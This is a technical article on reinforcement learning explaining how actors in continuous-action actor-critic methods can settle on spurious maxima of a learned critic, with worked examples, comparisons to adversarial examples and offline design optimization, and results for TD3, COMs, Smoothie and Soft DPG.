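# Spurious maxima and sharp peaks in learned critics over continuous actions

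## How an actor climbs a learned critic, and what a spurious maximum is

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the result, and changes its behavior to score higher. When actions are continuous, such as the torques on a robot's joints or the angle of a steering wheel, many standard methods train two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The critic estimates how good each action is in each situation. The actor outputs an action, and training shifts that action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. This works well as long as the critic is roughly right. Where its estimate is too high, the error can form a peak on which the actor settles, much as gradient search finds inputs that fool an image classifier.

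### States, returns and the critic's training targets

A state s is the information the program has at one time step, and an action a is its output, here a list of real numbers, each within fixed bounds. The environment then produces a reward r and a next state s'. The return is the sum of all rewards from some step onward, with each reward multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, once for every step of delay. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Silver, Lever and colleagues, 2014) defines the value of an action as the expected return from taking a in s and following the policy afterwards. This is the true value, Q(s,a). Nobody has a formula for it in any interesting task, so a network, the critic Q̂(s,a), approximates it. At a fixed state, the critic is a function of the action alone, and its graph is the critic landscape.

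One could fit the critic to returns observed at the end of each episode. Most methods with continuous actions use bootstrapping instead. After a recorded step from s to s' with reward r, the training target is

y = r + γ Q̂(s', π(s'))

where π(s') is the actor's action at the next state, and training shrinks the squared gap between Q̂(s,a) and y. As Jaeger and Geiger (2023), in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain, such a target does not depend on which policy gathered the data. Old steps kept in a replay buffer, a store of past experience, therefore remain usable. The policy that did gather the data is the behavior policy: often an earlier actor plus some random noise, sometimes a different controller altogether. The price of bootstrapping is that part of every target is the critic's own output.

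### The action gradient

With five possible actions a program can evaluate all five and take the best. A continuous range would need a global search at every state and every update. Silver and colleagues replaced the search with a small step uphill. For an actor with parameters θ and expected return J(θ), they proved that, under smoothness conditions,

∇θ J(θ) = E[ ∇θ πθ(s) · ∇a Q(s,a) ], with the second factor taken at a = πθ(s).

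That second factor is the action gradient, which is how the value changes when the action changes slightly from the actor's current output. The first factor is how that action responds to each of the actor's parameters. The deterministic policy gradient is the product of the two, averaged over the states the actor visits. Surprisingly, the theorem has no term for how changing the actor changes which states it visits.

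The theorem uses the true value, but the algorithms built on it substitute the learned critic. These include DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), its successor TD3, and soft actor-critic (SAC), whose actor outputs a probability distribution and is rewarded for randomness. Silver and colleagues warned in the same paper that the resulting update need not follow the true gradient and may not even point uphill. They also gave conditions that make the substitution harmless, which accurate values alone do not guarantee. The critic's action gradient must have a particular linear form, and the critic's parameters must minimize the squared error of that gradient.

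Even with a perfect critic, the actor receives only the slope at a single action, which doesn't show whether there is a higher peak elsewhere. *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (2025) lists this among the drawbacks of training a separate actor.

### What the critic's loss leaves open

The critic's loss compares values at recorded actions and has no term for slopes. Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, point out that it therefore constrains neither the correctness nor the smoothness of the action gradient. For example, suppose the true value at some state is 1 − a² for actions between −1 and 1, and the critic adds a ripple, 0.01 · sin(200a). The critic's estimate is never off by more than 0.01, an error any practitioner would accept. But the ripple's slope swings between −2 and 2, while the true slope never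 exceeds 2 in size, so at actions all along the range the critic sends the actor in the wrong direction.

D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, express the same point as a bound. The error in the policy gradient is at most L/(1 − γ) times the average error in the action gradient at the actor's own actions, where L is a Lipschitz constant that limits how fast the actor's output can change. The bound does not include the error in the value itself. Saglam and Kalogerias (2024), in *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms*, also identify the need for precise action gradients as the weak point of these methods.

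Na and Lee also built a one-state task small enough to plot, with a reward of 1 for actions near 0.5 and 0 for all other actions. After DDPG training, the critic varied irregularly across the range of actions, and its gradient was even noisier. This shows that the problem can occur but gives little evidence of how often, because it is a single toy task with a reward chosen to be awkward.

In a continuous state space, a program rarely meets exactly the same state twice, so the buffer holds very few actions for any given state. The network extrapolates the values of all other actions from similar states. An off-data action is one unlike those the critic was trained on in similar states. The critic may overestimate or underestimate the value of such an action, but the two errors have different effects because gradient ascent moves toward overestimated actions.

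Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, based a proof on this asymmetry. The proof compares one small actor update along the critic's gradient with the update that the true value's gradient would give. Because each gradient is the steepest way up for its own function, the critic's estimate is at least as high after the first update as after the second, while the true value is no higher. So if the critic's estimate is, on average, at least as high as the true value after the second update, the same holds after the first. They also tested DDPG on two simulated walking tasks, compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the returns of 1,000 episodes, and found clear overestimation.

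Overestimation can trap the actor only if the error varies with the action. A critic that is 5 too high at every action in a state still has exactly the right slopes.

### A worked example

Keep the true value 1 − a² on actions from −1 to 1. The best action is 0, with a value of 1. Now let the critic be correct except for one bump of height 0.8 and standard deviation 0.05, centered on 0.7:

Q̂(a) = 1 − a² + 0.8 · exp( −(a − 0.7)² / (2 · 0.05²) )

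If the recorded actions at this state and similar ones all lie outside the range 0.55 to 0.85, the bump adds less than 0.0001 to the squared error at each of them, so it barely affects the critic's loss.

An actor starts at 0.9 and climbs the critic's estimate in small steps. The slope there is about −1.8, which is correct, so the action falls toward 0. It would reach 0 with a correct critic, but here it stops near 0.696, where the upward slope of the bump cancels the downward slope of 1 − a². There the estimate is about 1.31, but the true value is about 0.52. The maximum true value in this state is 1, so the estimate is unattainable and the actor loses almost half of the available value.

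This is a spurious maximum, a local maximum of the critic that exists because the estimate is wrong there. The bump is 0.12 wide at half its height, or 6% of the range. Its basin of attraction, the set of starting actions from which gradient ascent ends on the bump, is much wider. It covers every action above about 0.565, or 22% of the range. Roughly 70% of the basin lies above the peak, between 0.696 and 1, where the critic's gradient correctly points toward 0 but the actor stops at the bump on the way.

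A false peak can stop the actor even when it is lower than the true maximum. If the bump's height is cut to 0.3, its top is at about 0.82, below the value of 1 at a = 0. A search over all actions would then choose 0, and the error would be harmless. But an actor that starts at 0.9 still stops on the bump, and any height above about 0.11 is enough to create a maximum there.

The example treats the action as if it moved freely. A real actor shares its parameters across all states, so updates for other states may carry the action over a narrow bump or onto one. Large steps can also carry it past a bump. Finding out how common such bumps are in trained critics requires measurement.

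### Narrow is not the same as false

Descriptions of the problem tend to conflate two separate properties of a peak, being sharp and being incorrect. Fujimoto and colleagues worry that a deterministic actor can overfit to "narrow peaks", and OpenAI's *Twin Delayed DDPG*, a tutorial page on TD3, describes a critic that develops an "incorrect sharp peak" which the policy quickly exploits. If the bump in the example is widened to a standard deviation of 0.2, it is 0.47 wide at half height, which is hardly a spike, but it is just as false. The actor then stops near 0.63, and the basin grows to about 41% of the range.

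A narrow peak can also be real. In Na and Lee's toy task, reward exists only in a thin band around 0.5, so the true value has a narrow peak, and a critic that flattened it would be wrong. Averaging the estimate over nearby actions, a common remedy, lowers both real and spurious thin peaks. A peak's shape may be a reason to suspect it, but only returns from taking the action can show whether it is false.

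### Four reasons for an actor to stop moving

A spurious maximum is one possible reason that an actor stops improving at a poor action. Three other common causes require different fixes.

The true value may itself have several hills. *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (Jain, Kosaka and colleagues, 2024) describes tasks in dexterous manipulation and in locomotion with restricted actions where the value as a function of the action has several local optima or breaks. An actor on a lower hill is at a genuine local maximum. Genuine and spurious maxima look the same from the critic alone, since both have zero gradient and lower estimates on either side. But the estimate at a genuine maximum is accurate, so more data or a better critic will not remove it. A wider search over actions helps in this case, but it can make matters worse when the maximum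 is spurious, since in the example above the false peak is also the global one.

A plateau is a range of actions over which the critic is flat, so the action gradient is zero or nearly zero. Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The problem with DDPG*, traced DDPG's failures on a very simple one-dimensional task to plateaus. The task's reward is sparse, and the true value under the current policy is constant over wide ranges of actions. The critic learns this shape more or less correctly, which leaves the actor with no direction to move in. The critic doesn't overestimate the value of the actor's action, and Matheron and colleagues note that overestimation plays no key role in the failure.

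Saturation is a separate problem, in which the actor's output is close to the edge of the permitted range. Many actors compute an unbounded number u and squash it with a = tanh(u), which keeps a between −1 and 1. The chain rule then multiplies the action gradient by 1 − a². *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (Shamass, 2026) gives this factor as 0.19 at an action of 0.9 and 0.02 at 0.99. In the worked example, an actor that starts at 0.99 has a correct slope of about −2 at its action, but only about −0.04 reaches u. The actor may therefore seem to have converged when it is only moving slowly. Such small factors are not rare. *Beyond Distributions* (2025) sampled the unsquashed outputs of a trained SAC policy and found that the factor was below 0.05 for 46.4% of them.

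Whether the edge is bad depends on the task. A small factor slows the actor, but Shamass argues that it does not by itself change where the actor would settle. He tested this on a cart that must stop at a target as quickly as possible. The best policy is full thrust one way and then full thrust the other, so the right action is always at an edge. Even with its gradient damped, ordinary SAC took 31.6 steps on average, against 30.3 for a calibrated optimum. When Shamass added a term that fully restored the lost gradient, the actor chose actions of magnitude 0.9 or more on 99% of its steps, but it switched direction at the wrong time and needed 195.5 steps.

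Real failures mix these categories. Matheron and colleagues' stuck actors were both on a plateau and saturated, and a critic that wrongly rises toward the edge of the action range can hold an actor there even without an interior peak. Telling the cases apart requires measuring the action gradient at the actor's action, the action's distance to the bounds, and the actual return that follows it.

### How a false value spreads, and what corrects it

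Bootstrapping spreads the error from one state to the states that lead to it. Let s' be the state of the worked example, with the actor at 0.696. Any recorded step into s' has the target r + γ · 1.31, where r + γ · 0.52 would be correct. With γ = 0.99, the target is too high by 0.79. If each state leads with certainty to the next and the critic fits its targets exactly, the excess is still about 0.72 ten steps before s' and 0.29 a hundred steps before. The values of those earlier states are wrong even where data is plentiful and the fit is perfect, and in those states the actor learns to prefer actions that lead to s'.

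Each update leaves some residual error. Fujimoto and colleagues unroll the recursion and show that the critic therefore estimates the discounted sum of future rewards minus future residuals. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) observes that training never directly minimizes the error at actions outside the data, so the residuals are worst there. A large buffer does not necessarily help. *MAD-TD* (2024) points out that the buffer may cover the states that an old and a new policy visit but lack the new policy's action at an old state, and the target uses the estimate for that pair. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes a feedback loop in which higher values for actions near an overestimated one can raise its value further, because networks are smooth.

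Taking the action breaks the loop. An online learner whose critic favors 0.696 will take that action, collect a return of about 0.52, and train on the result. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) call this "corrective feedback" in *DisCor*. The policy chooses the actions whose values are too high, and so gathers the data that lowers them. Underestimates are not corrected this way, because a policy that maximizes expected return avoids the undervalued actions, as *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) notes. Offline learning has no such correction for either kind of error because the dataset is fixed, so the learner gets no new actions and rewards to compare with its estimates, as *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

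Saturation can also weaken the online remedy, depending on where the exploration noise is added. DDPG and TD3 add noise to the action after the squashing, so even a saturated actor tries actions a little inside the edge. SAC adds it to u, before the squashing, and *Striving for Simplicity and Performance in Off-Policy DRL* (2019) shows that this noise barely changes the action when u is large. The learner then keeps trying actions near the edge and learns little about other actions.

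Corrective feedback is also limited by bootstrapping, even when the learner explores freely. It works well when the training label is the true outcome, but with bootstrapping, the label for the action just tried includes the critic's estimate at the next state. If that estimate is wrong, repeating the action does not help. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a tree of seven states. Every trial passes through the root but reaches only one leaf. The errors originate at the leaves, so the states that cause an error get far less training than the states it affects. They prove that in a family of such problems with depth H, learning from the policy's own data can take a number of updates that grows exponentially in H, even though every transition is available. The trees have two discrete actions and were built to be hard, so the theorem does not show that correction is usually this slow.

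The bump is easier to correct when the states after s' already have good estimates. A few tries at 0.696 then lower the estimate there. Estimates for the states before s' recover later, as training recomputes their targets from the lowered estimate.

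## Gradient ascent on a learned objective: the comparison with adversarial inputs

In offline model-based optimization, engineers design robot bodies, proteins or materials from old test results, which is a simpler version of the actor's problem. They fit a network f̂ to a fixed set of designs x and measured scores y, then change a design step by step in the direction that raises f̂(x). Because the training targets are measured, there is no bootstrapping, and no new score arrives until the search is over. It is the easiest place to check the comparison between a spurious maximum and an adversarial example, an input altered slightly to make a classifier fail.

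### The linear account of adversarial examples

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that needs no peaks at all. Suppose a model's output is w · x, a weighted sum of n inputs, and an attacker may change each input by at most ε. The most effective attack adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts it wherever the weight is negative. The output then rises by

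ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

where m is the average size of a weight. No single input changes much, but all n changes push the output the same way.

Suppose an output is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker changes every input by ε = 0.1 in the direction of its weight's sign, the output rises by 1. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most contributions cancel and the output typically moves by about 0.03. With six inputs and the same weights, the aligned change moves the output by 0.006 and a random one by about 0.0025. For n weights of equal size, the ratio between the two changes is √n, regardless of how large the weights are. That is about 32 for 1,000 inputs and 2.4 for six.

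Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common deep networks are close enough to linear for the same attack to work using the gradient of the loss. They tested it on handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25. The attack raised the error of a linear classifier for 3s versus 7s from 1.6% to 99%, and a deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Training on altered digits with their correct labels cut that figure to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more, because random changes rarely line up with the gradient.

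Later evidence supports the role of dimension better than that of linearity. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an adversarial change crosses many of a network's linear pieces, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around the original image. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained 192 networks on three image collections, each at four resolutions. Adversarial examples became easier to make as the resolution rose, but the experiments don't establish whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

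An adversarial example in this sense stays close to a real image, but a design search or an actor has no such limit. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, removed the limit, which makes their experiment closer to the actor's situation. They started from random noise and climbed a classifier's confidence in a chosen class until it passed 90%. On small color images with 3,072 input values, the resulting pictures varied in about 3,060 independent directions, while real images of one class varied in roughly 10 to 20. The inputs that the classifier confidently assigns to a class therefore span almost all the dimensions of the input space, and very few of them resemble the class.

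### Conservative Objective Models

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) turns the search for adversarial inputs into a training method, known as COMs, for design models. It adapts the method from *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which penalizes critics in a similar way.

Each round of training starts by drawing designs x₀ from the data. From each one, the method takes 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current model, which leads to an endpoint x_T. It treats these endpoints as adversarial inputs, since they are where the model's own gradient leads, and then updates the model to reduce the loss

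L = mean (f̂(x₀) − y)² + α · [ mean f̂(x_T) − mean f̂(x₀) ]

The squared term is ordinary regression. The bracketed term lowers the model's estimates at the endpoints and raises them on the data, because lowering alone could also reduce the estimates for recorded designs. The endpoints change as the model changes, so the next round applies the penalty wherever ascent now ends. In the bump example, ascent from 0.9 would end on the bump, and the penalty would lower the estimate there.

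Training adjusts the weight α so that the average estimate at the endpoints exceeds the average on the data by no more than a margin τ. For continuous designs τ is 0.5, which allows an average gain of half a standard deviation because the method rescales scores to unit variance. After training, the search starts from the best recorded designs and again takes 50 steps, which keeps it within the region the penalty covered.

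Trabucco and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough and under idealized assumptions about the network, the average estimated score of the endpoints is no higher than their average true score. The estimate for a single endpoint can still be too high.

COMs share a search step with adversarial training, but the true score of an endpoint is unknown, so the penalty lowers the estimate whether or not the rise along the path was real. By contrast, Goodfellow and colleagues knew the correct label for every adversarial input, because a digit with slightly altered pixels is still the same digit. Trabucco and colleagues call the resemblance to adversarial examples superficial, and they warn that smoothing the model may not help where the true function is itself rough. This is the case in some of their test problems, including one where a small change to the angle of a robot's front leg sharply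 lowers the robot's true score.

### What the penalty gained

They tested COMs on seven tasks, four with continuous designs and three with DNA or protein sequences. Each method proposed 128 designs, and the main result was the true score of the best one, averaged over eight trials. Across the tasks, COMs averaged 0.985, plain gradient ascent 0.750, and ascent on the mean of several models 0.852. For the continuous tasks, the best-of-128 scores below come from *Design-Bench* (2022), a paper by the same four researchers, and the medians come from the COMs paper.

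| Task | Dimensions | Best in data | Plain ascent, best of 128 | COMs, best of 128 | Plain ascent, median | COMs, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting material | 86 | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
| Ant robot body | 60 | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.944 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty robot body | 56 | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.949 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Hopper controller weights | 5,126 | 1.000 | 1.035 | 2.056 | 0.092 | 0.375 |

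On the Ant task, plain ascent started from good designs and made them much worse, as one would expect if it followed errors in the model. COMs avoided this. On the superconductor task, plain ascent did better than COMs, probably because much of the rise it followed was real and COMs' penalty suppressed it. The "true" score in that task is a random forest's prediction, so it is weaker evidence than a physical measurement or a simulation.

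The medians matter more than the best-of-128 scores for the comparison with an actor. A laboratory can test 128 designs and keep the best, but a deterministic actor outputs one action per state. COMs' median design did not clearly beat the best recorded design on any of the four tasks, though the penalty prevented most of the damage on the two robot-body tasks.

Trabucco and colleagues also tracked the true score during the ascent. With a plain model, the score could reach a good level after a well-chosen number of steps, but it soon fell as the search continued, whereas with COMs it stayed high. This stability arguably matters more than the higher peak scores, because without new measurements nobody can tell when to stop a search on a plain model. An actor has the same problem, since it keeps climbing the critic for as long as training lasts.

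Much of COMs' lead in average score comes from one task, the Hopper controller. Without it, COMs average about 0.81, compared with 0.70 for plain gradient ascent and 0.79 for CbAS, which samples designs from a generative model. *"Noisier" Noise Contrastive Estimation is (Almost) Maximum Likelihood* (2024) reports a known bug in Design-Bench that concerns the Hopper task, though its effect on these scores is unclear.

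### Results since 2021

Plain gradient ascent was a stronger baseline than its reputation suggested. *Design-Bench* found that it matched complex generative methods on four of eight tasks after inputs and scores were rescaled and the step size was adjusted to the number of dimensions, though it remained sensitive to the number of steps.

*ROMO* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2023) identified a drawback of the penalty. The paper studied problems in which some parts of a design are fixed, such as the air temperature around a boiler, so the search often has to start from a mediocre design. To reach a good one, it must then pass through designs unlike any in the data. If the model assigns low values to all such designs, the search stops at a local maximum that the penalty helped create, even if the best design is close to recorded ones. COMs usually start the search from the best designs in the dataset,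 which hides this problem.

In the largest recent comparison, *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 25 methods on five tasks, which did not include the Hopper controller. The paper's own method had the best mean rank, 3.1, while COMs had 10.3 and plain ascent 12.0. The difference between COMs and plain ascent varied widely by task. The COMs penalty helped a lot where plain ascent went badly wrong, as on the Ant body, where COMs scored 0.916 against 0.273. COMs also led on D'Kitty, 0.949 against 0.853. Plain ascent was slightly ahead on both DNA tasks and clearly ahead on superconductors, so the penalty can lower scores when ascent doesn't go badly wrong.

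Researchers still use the idea and describe the problem that prompted it. *Conservative quantum offline model-based optimization* (2025) applies the penalty to a quantum model and finds each adversarial input with a single ascent step. In *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, Dao and Nguyen (2025) instead penalize a measure of the model's sharpness and report gains of up to 9.6% for existing methods. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) lists exploiting adversarial regions as a standard weakness of gradient ascent.

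### An actor in place of the design search

Searching for an action with a critic at one state uses the same basic step as searching for a design with a learned model. Both searches follow the model's gradient, which does not indicate where the data end. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, notes that maximizing return itself moves a policy away from its training data. The same happens to policies guided by critic gradients at run time. In *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one such gradient led to actions far from the data that had very high estimates but did not perform well.

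Good average accuracy does not protect either search. Qian and colleagues review a proof about a family of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. A learner can predict these functions well on average from a reasonable number of samples, and anyone who knows the function can minimize it easily. But no algorithm given only the samples can guarantee a value much less than 1/2 above the minimum, because the samples contain too little information about where the minimum is.

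They add a positive result for gradient descent on convex functions. Suppose the model's gradient is wrong by at most ζ at every point that the search visits, the true gradient never exceeds G, and no two points in the domain are more than D apart. Then the average of the T visited points has a true value within

ζ · D + (G + ζ) · D / √T

of the minimum. The second term shrinks as the search continues, but the first does not. As in D'Oro and Jaśkowski's bound for actors, what counts is the accuracy of the slopes where the search actually goes.

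The comparison is weaker when actions have few dimensions. The simulated Hopper robot has three action dimensions and the Ant robot has eight. If the weights are equal, an aligned change is at most 1.7 times as effective as a typical random one for Hopper and 2.8 times for Ant, compared with 55 times for an image with 3,072 values. The critic's input also includes the state, which often has many more dimensions, but the actor cannot change the state it is in. Many tiny slope errors therefore cannot add up as they do in an image, and a false peak in a three-dimensional action space must come from a larger local error. Such errors are possible because the actor may move across the whole range of actions, not just a distance ε. The number of dimensions alone also predicts little in the design tasks, where plain ascent did well with 86 dimensions and failed badly with 60.

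An actor is also a worse optimizer than a design search, which can be an advantage. A design search adjusts each design separately, whereas one actor network must produce actions for every state, so it usually misses the critic's exact maximum for any given state. In *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020) gave a policy network the critic's gradient at the current state and let it revise its action several times before acting. This more thorough search came closer to the critic's maximum, but the critic's overestimation grew.

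To control this, they strengthened an existing safeguard that trains the critic on the mean of two estimates minus a multiple of their standard deviation. Raising the multiple from 1 to 2.5 reduced the overestimation and made training more stable. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) likewise warns that a better optimizer of an inaccurate critic can produce a worse policy. Sharing one network probably protects best against narrow errors at only a few states. If the critic makes the same error across many similar states, the updates from those states all push the actor the same way.

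The largest difference is access to new data. An online actor gets corrective feedback from its own actions, while a design search ends before anyone tests its result. An actor that learns from a fixed dataset is in one respect worse off than the design search, because its critic's bootstrapped targets can become wrong as the actor strays from the data. The scores used to train a design model stay correct however far the search goes.

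## Averaging over nearby actions: TD3, smoothed values and Soft DPG

One defense against a narrow false peak is to average the critic over a small range of actions, so that a spike counts for little next to the values around it. Fujimoto and colleagues built this into TD3 in 2018 because they were concerned that deterministic policies overfit to narrow peaks. Their technique, target policy smoothing, adds random noise to the next action when TD3 computes the critic's training target:

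y = r + γ · min( Q̂₁(s', π(s') + ε), Q̂₂(s', π(s') + ε) )

The noise ε is normal with a standard deviation of 0.2, clipped at −0.5 and 0.5. Each update draws fresh noise, so the averaging happens over many updates. Unlike DDPG, TD3 also trains two critics, uses the smaller of their estimates in the target, and updates the actor only once for every two critic updates.

### Returns with and without smoothing

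Fujimoto and colleagues removed each component in turn and also added each one alone to a retuned DDPG. The table gives the average return at the end of training, over 10 trials of a million steps on four simulated robots.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
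| TD3 without delayed actor updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| TD3 without the two-critic minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Retuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Retuned DDPG with smoothing | 9,023 | 908 | 2,961 | 872 |

Without smoothing, TD3 lost 28% of its return on Hopper and 12% on Walker2d, but less than 1% on Ant. Smoothing alone did not help DDPG on Hopper, where the return fell from 1,062 to 908. The ablation has no error bars, but the paper's main results include the standard deviation of full TD3's return across trials. It was 540 on Walker2d, about the size of the loss there, and 115 on Hopper, where the loss was far larger.

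These numbers are returns, and Fujimoto and colleagues did not plot a critic as a function of the action, so the ablation contains no evidence that the critics had narrow peaks or that smoothing removed any. Removing the delayed actor updates, which involve no averaging over actions, lowered returns on Hopper almost exactly as much as removing smoothing did. The paper also suggests that smoothing might help by reducing the variance of the training targets and by favoring actions that still work when something disturbs them. Either effect could raise returns even if the critic had no false peaks.

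### What averaging does to the bump

The false peak in the worked example was 0.8 high with a standard deviation of 0.05. Averaging the critic over noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 keeps the bump's area the same but increases its standard deviation to √(0.05² + 0.2²), or about 0.206, and lowers its height to about 0.19. The flattened bump rises most steeply near 0.49, where its slope is about 0.57 and the parabola's is −0.99. The total slope is negative from the bump almost all the way down to 0, so the false maximum disappears. An actor that starts at 0.9 and climbs the averaged curve ends at about 0.005, almost exactly the best action.

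Averaging lowers the height of a wider bump, with a standard deviation of 0.2, only from 0.8 to 0.57. The spread-out bump also erases the correct maximum at 0, so the averaged curve has only one maximum, a false one near 0.52. All starting actions then lead to the false peak, compared with about 41% before averaging.

These calculations assume an actor that climbs the averaged curve. TD3's actor instead climbs the raw critic at the current state, and the noise affects only the next action in the critic's target. Suppose the actor has settled on the narrow bump in state s', at 0.696. In the targets for steps into s', smoothing lowers the average estimate from 1.31 to about 0.68, much closer to the true value of 0.52. Much less of the error therefore reaches earlier states, but the bump in s' remains and the actor stays on it. Fujimoto and colleagues expected noisy targets to make the critic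 smoother too, but any such effect on the bump in s' would be indirect.

### Learning the averaged curve

Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies*, trained the actor on the averaged curve itself. Their policy adds normal noise with covariance Σ(s) to a central action, and they define the smoothed value as

Q̃(s,a) = E[ Q(s, ã) ], with ã drawn from a normal distribution centered on a with covariance Σ(s).

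Q̃(s, a) is the expected return from aiming at a in state s, with the usual noise, and then following the noisy policy. The Smoothie algorithm trains a network to estimate Q̃ directly. For each recorded action ã, it draws a "phantom action" a from the noise around ã. It then moves the estimate at a toward r + γ Q̃(s', π(s')), where r and s' are the reward and next state recorded after ã, and π(s') is the center of the policy at s'.

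An outcome recorded at one action therefore also trains the estimates at nearby actions. The worked example had no recorded actions between 0.55 and 0.85. With noise of 0.2, a recorded action of 0.9 produces a phantom action in that gap about 36% of the time, so the loss now penalizes the bump. The exact method gives more weight to actions the behavior policy rarely chose. Nachum and colleagues left these weights out and assumed the recorded actions were spread almost evenly, which is a rough approximation when most of them are close to an earlier actor's outputs.

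Smoothie also learns how much noise to use, from the identity

∂Q̃/∂Σ = ½ · ∂²Q̃/∂a²

The noise shrinks where the averaged curve bends downward, as on a hilltop, and grows where it bends upward, as in a valley. They tested this on a task with one state and a reward with two humps, starting the actor on the lower one. DDPG stayed there, although it had explored widely enough for its critic to learn about the higher hump. Smoothie reached the higher hump. Its noise shrank at first, grew as the actor crossed the valley, and fell to nearly zero at the peak.

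Both humps are real, so the experiment is evidence that averaging can help an actor escape a real local maximum, but it doesn't test false ones. Learned noise could even be a disadvantage at a false maximum, because the noise shrinks there too and the averaging then covers a smaller range of nearby actions.

The paper also states that smoothing can remove local optima but never add them, which is true with one action dimension but not with two. Suppose a narrow ridge climbs from a low hill to a high one. Averaging can lower the ridge more than it lowers the low hill, which then becomes a new local maximum.

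On simulated robots, averaged over six runs, Smoothie matched or beat DDPG on every task and doubled DDPG's return on Hopper. Smoothie also penalized large changes to the policy, which improved results significantly on Hopper and Humanoid, so it is unclear how much averaging alone contributed.

### Soft DPG

Na and Lee published Soft DPG in May 2026 for tasks whose rewards jump, where the true value may have no usable slope. Their one-state task, described earlier, is an extreme case because the slope of its reward is zero everywhere except at the two edges of the rewarded interval around 0.5, where it is undefined. In their plots, the critic of their own algorithm, Soft DDPG, matched the rewarded region better than DDPG's irregular critic and had steadier slopes.

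Soft DDPG uses noise in two places. For the critic's target it averages over 50 noisy next actions, much as TD3 does over time. For the actor it replaces the action gradient with an estimate that uses only the critic's values:

∇θ J = E[ ∇θ πθ(s) · (ã − πθ(s)) / σ² · Q̂(s, ã) ]

Here ã is the actor's action plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Each noisy action shifts the actor's output toward that action in proportion to its estimated value. These shifts cancel on average if the critic is flat, and otherwise point toward the side with higher estimates. Their average equals the slope of the noise-averaged critic, so this actor, unlike TD3's, is updated to increase an averaged value estimate.

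In the one-state task, if the rewarded interval is 0.1 wide, averaging with noise of 0.2 turns the reward into a smooth hill about 0.2 high, with its top still at 0.5. An actor that outputs 0.2 then has an upward slope to follow toward the rewarded interval, although the original reward is flat around 0.2.

However, the averaged targets do not explain the cleaner critic, because the task has only one state and noise in the next action changes every target by the same constant. Both critics are fitted to a function with the same two jumps. The difference may come from steadier targets or from the actions each actor took. It could also be chance, since there is only one plot for each method.

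The value that Nachum and colleagues smooth in Smoothie already assumes a noisy policy at every later step. With the same fixed noise, the actors in Smoothie and in Na and Lee's Soft DDPG are therefore meant to climb the same function. Na and Lee nevertheless count Smoothie among the earlier methods that smooth the ordinary value, and contrast their own approach with those methods. In practice, Smoothie trains a network on the averaged function and differentiates it, while Soft DDPG trains on the unaveraged function and estimates the averaged slope from samples.

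They also prove a bound on the error that the noise introduces. The value of any state changes by at most

σ√m / (1 − γ) · ( L_R + ½ γ L_P V_max )

where m is the number of action dimensions, L_R and L_P limit how fast the reward and the transition probabilities change with the action, and V_max is the largest possible value. For Ant, with m = 8, σ = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the factor in front is about 57, so the guarantee is loose. It also assumes a reward without jumps, which excludes the one-state task.

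### Soft DPG on the benchmarks

Na and Lee compared Soft DDPG with DDPG on seven simulated control tasks, each with its ordinary reward and with a stepped version of it. In the stepped Ant task, for example, the robot earns 50 points the first time it passes each of six distances. The table gives mean returns and standard deviations over five runs for six of the seven tasks.

| Task | Stepped, DDPG | Stepped, Soft DDPG | Ordinary, DDPG | Ordinary, Soft DDPG |
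|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 191 ± 60 | 272 ± 6 | 1,704 ± 697 | 3,742 ± 721 |
| Hopper | 15 ± 4 | 22 ± 9 | 1,244 ± 567 | 884 ± 144 |
| Walker2d | 13 ± 4 | 80 ± 47 | 2,218 ± 1,037 | 1,650 ± 382 |
| Humanoid | 580 ± 321 | 144 ± 15 | 2,496 ± 695 | 438 ± 3 |
| Inverted pendulum | 10,275 ± 54 | 10,383 ± 3 | 893 ± 82 | 858 ± 132 |
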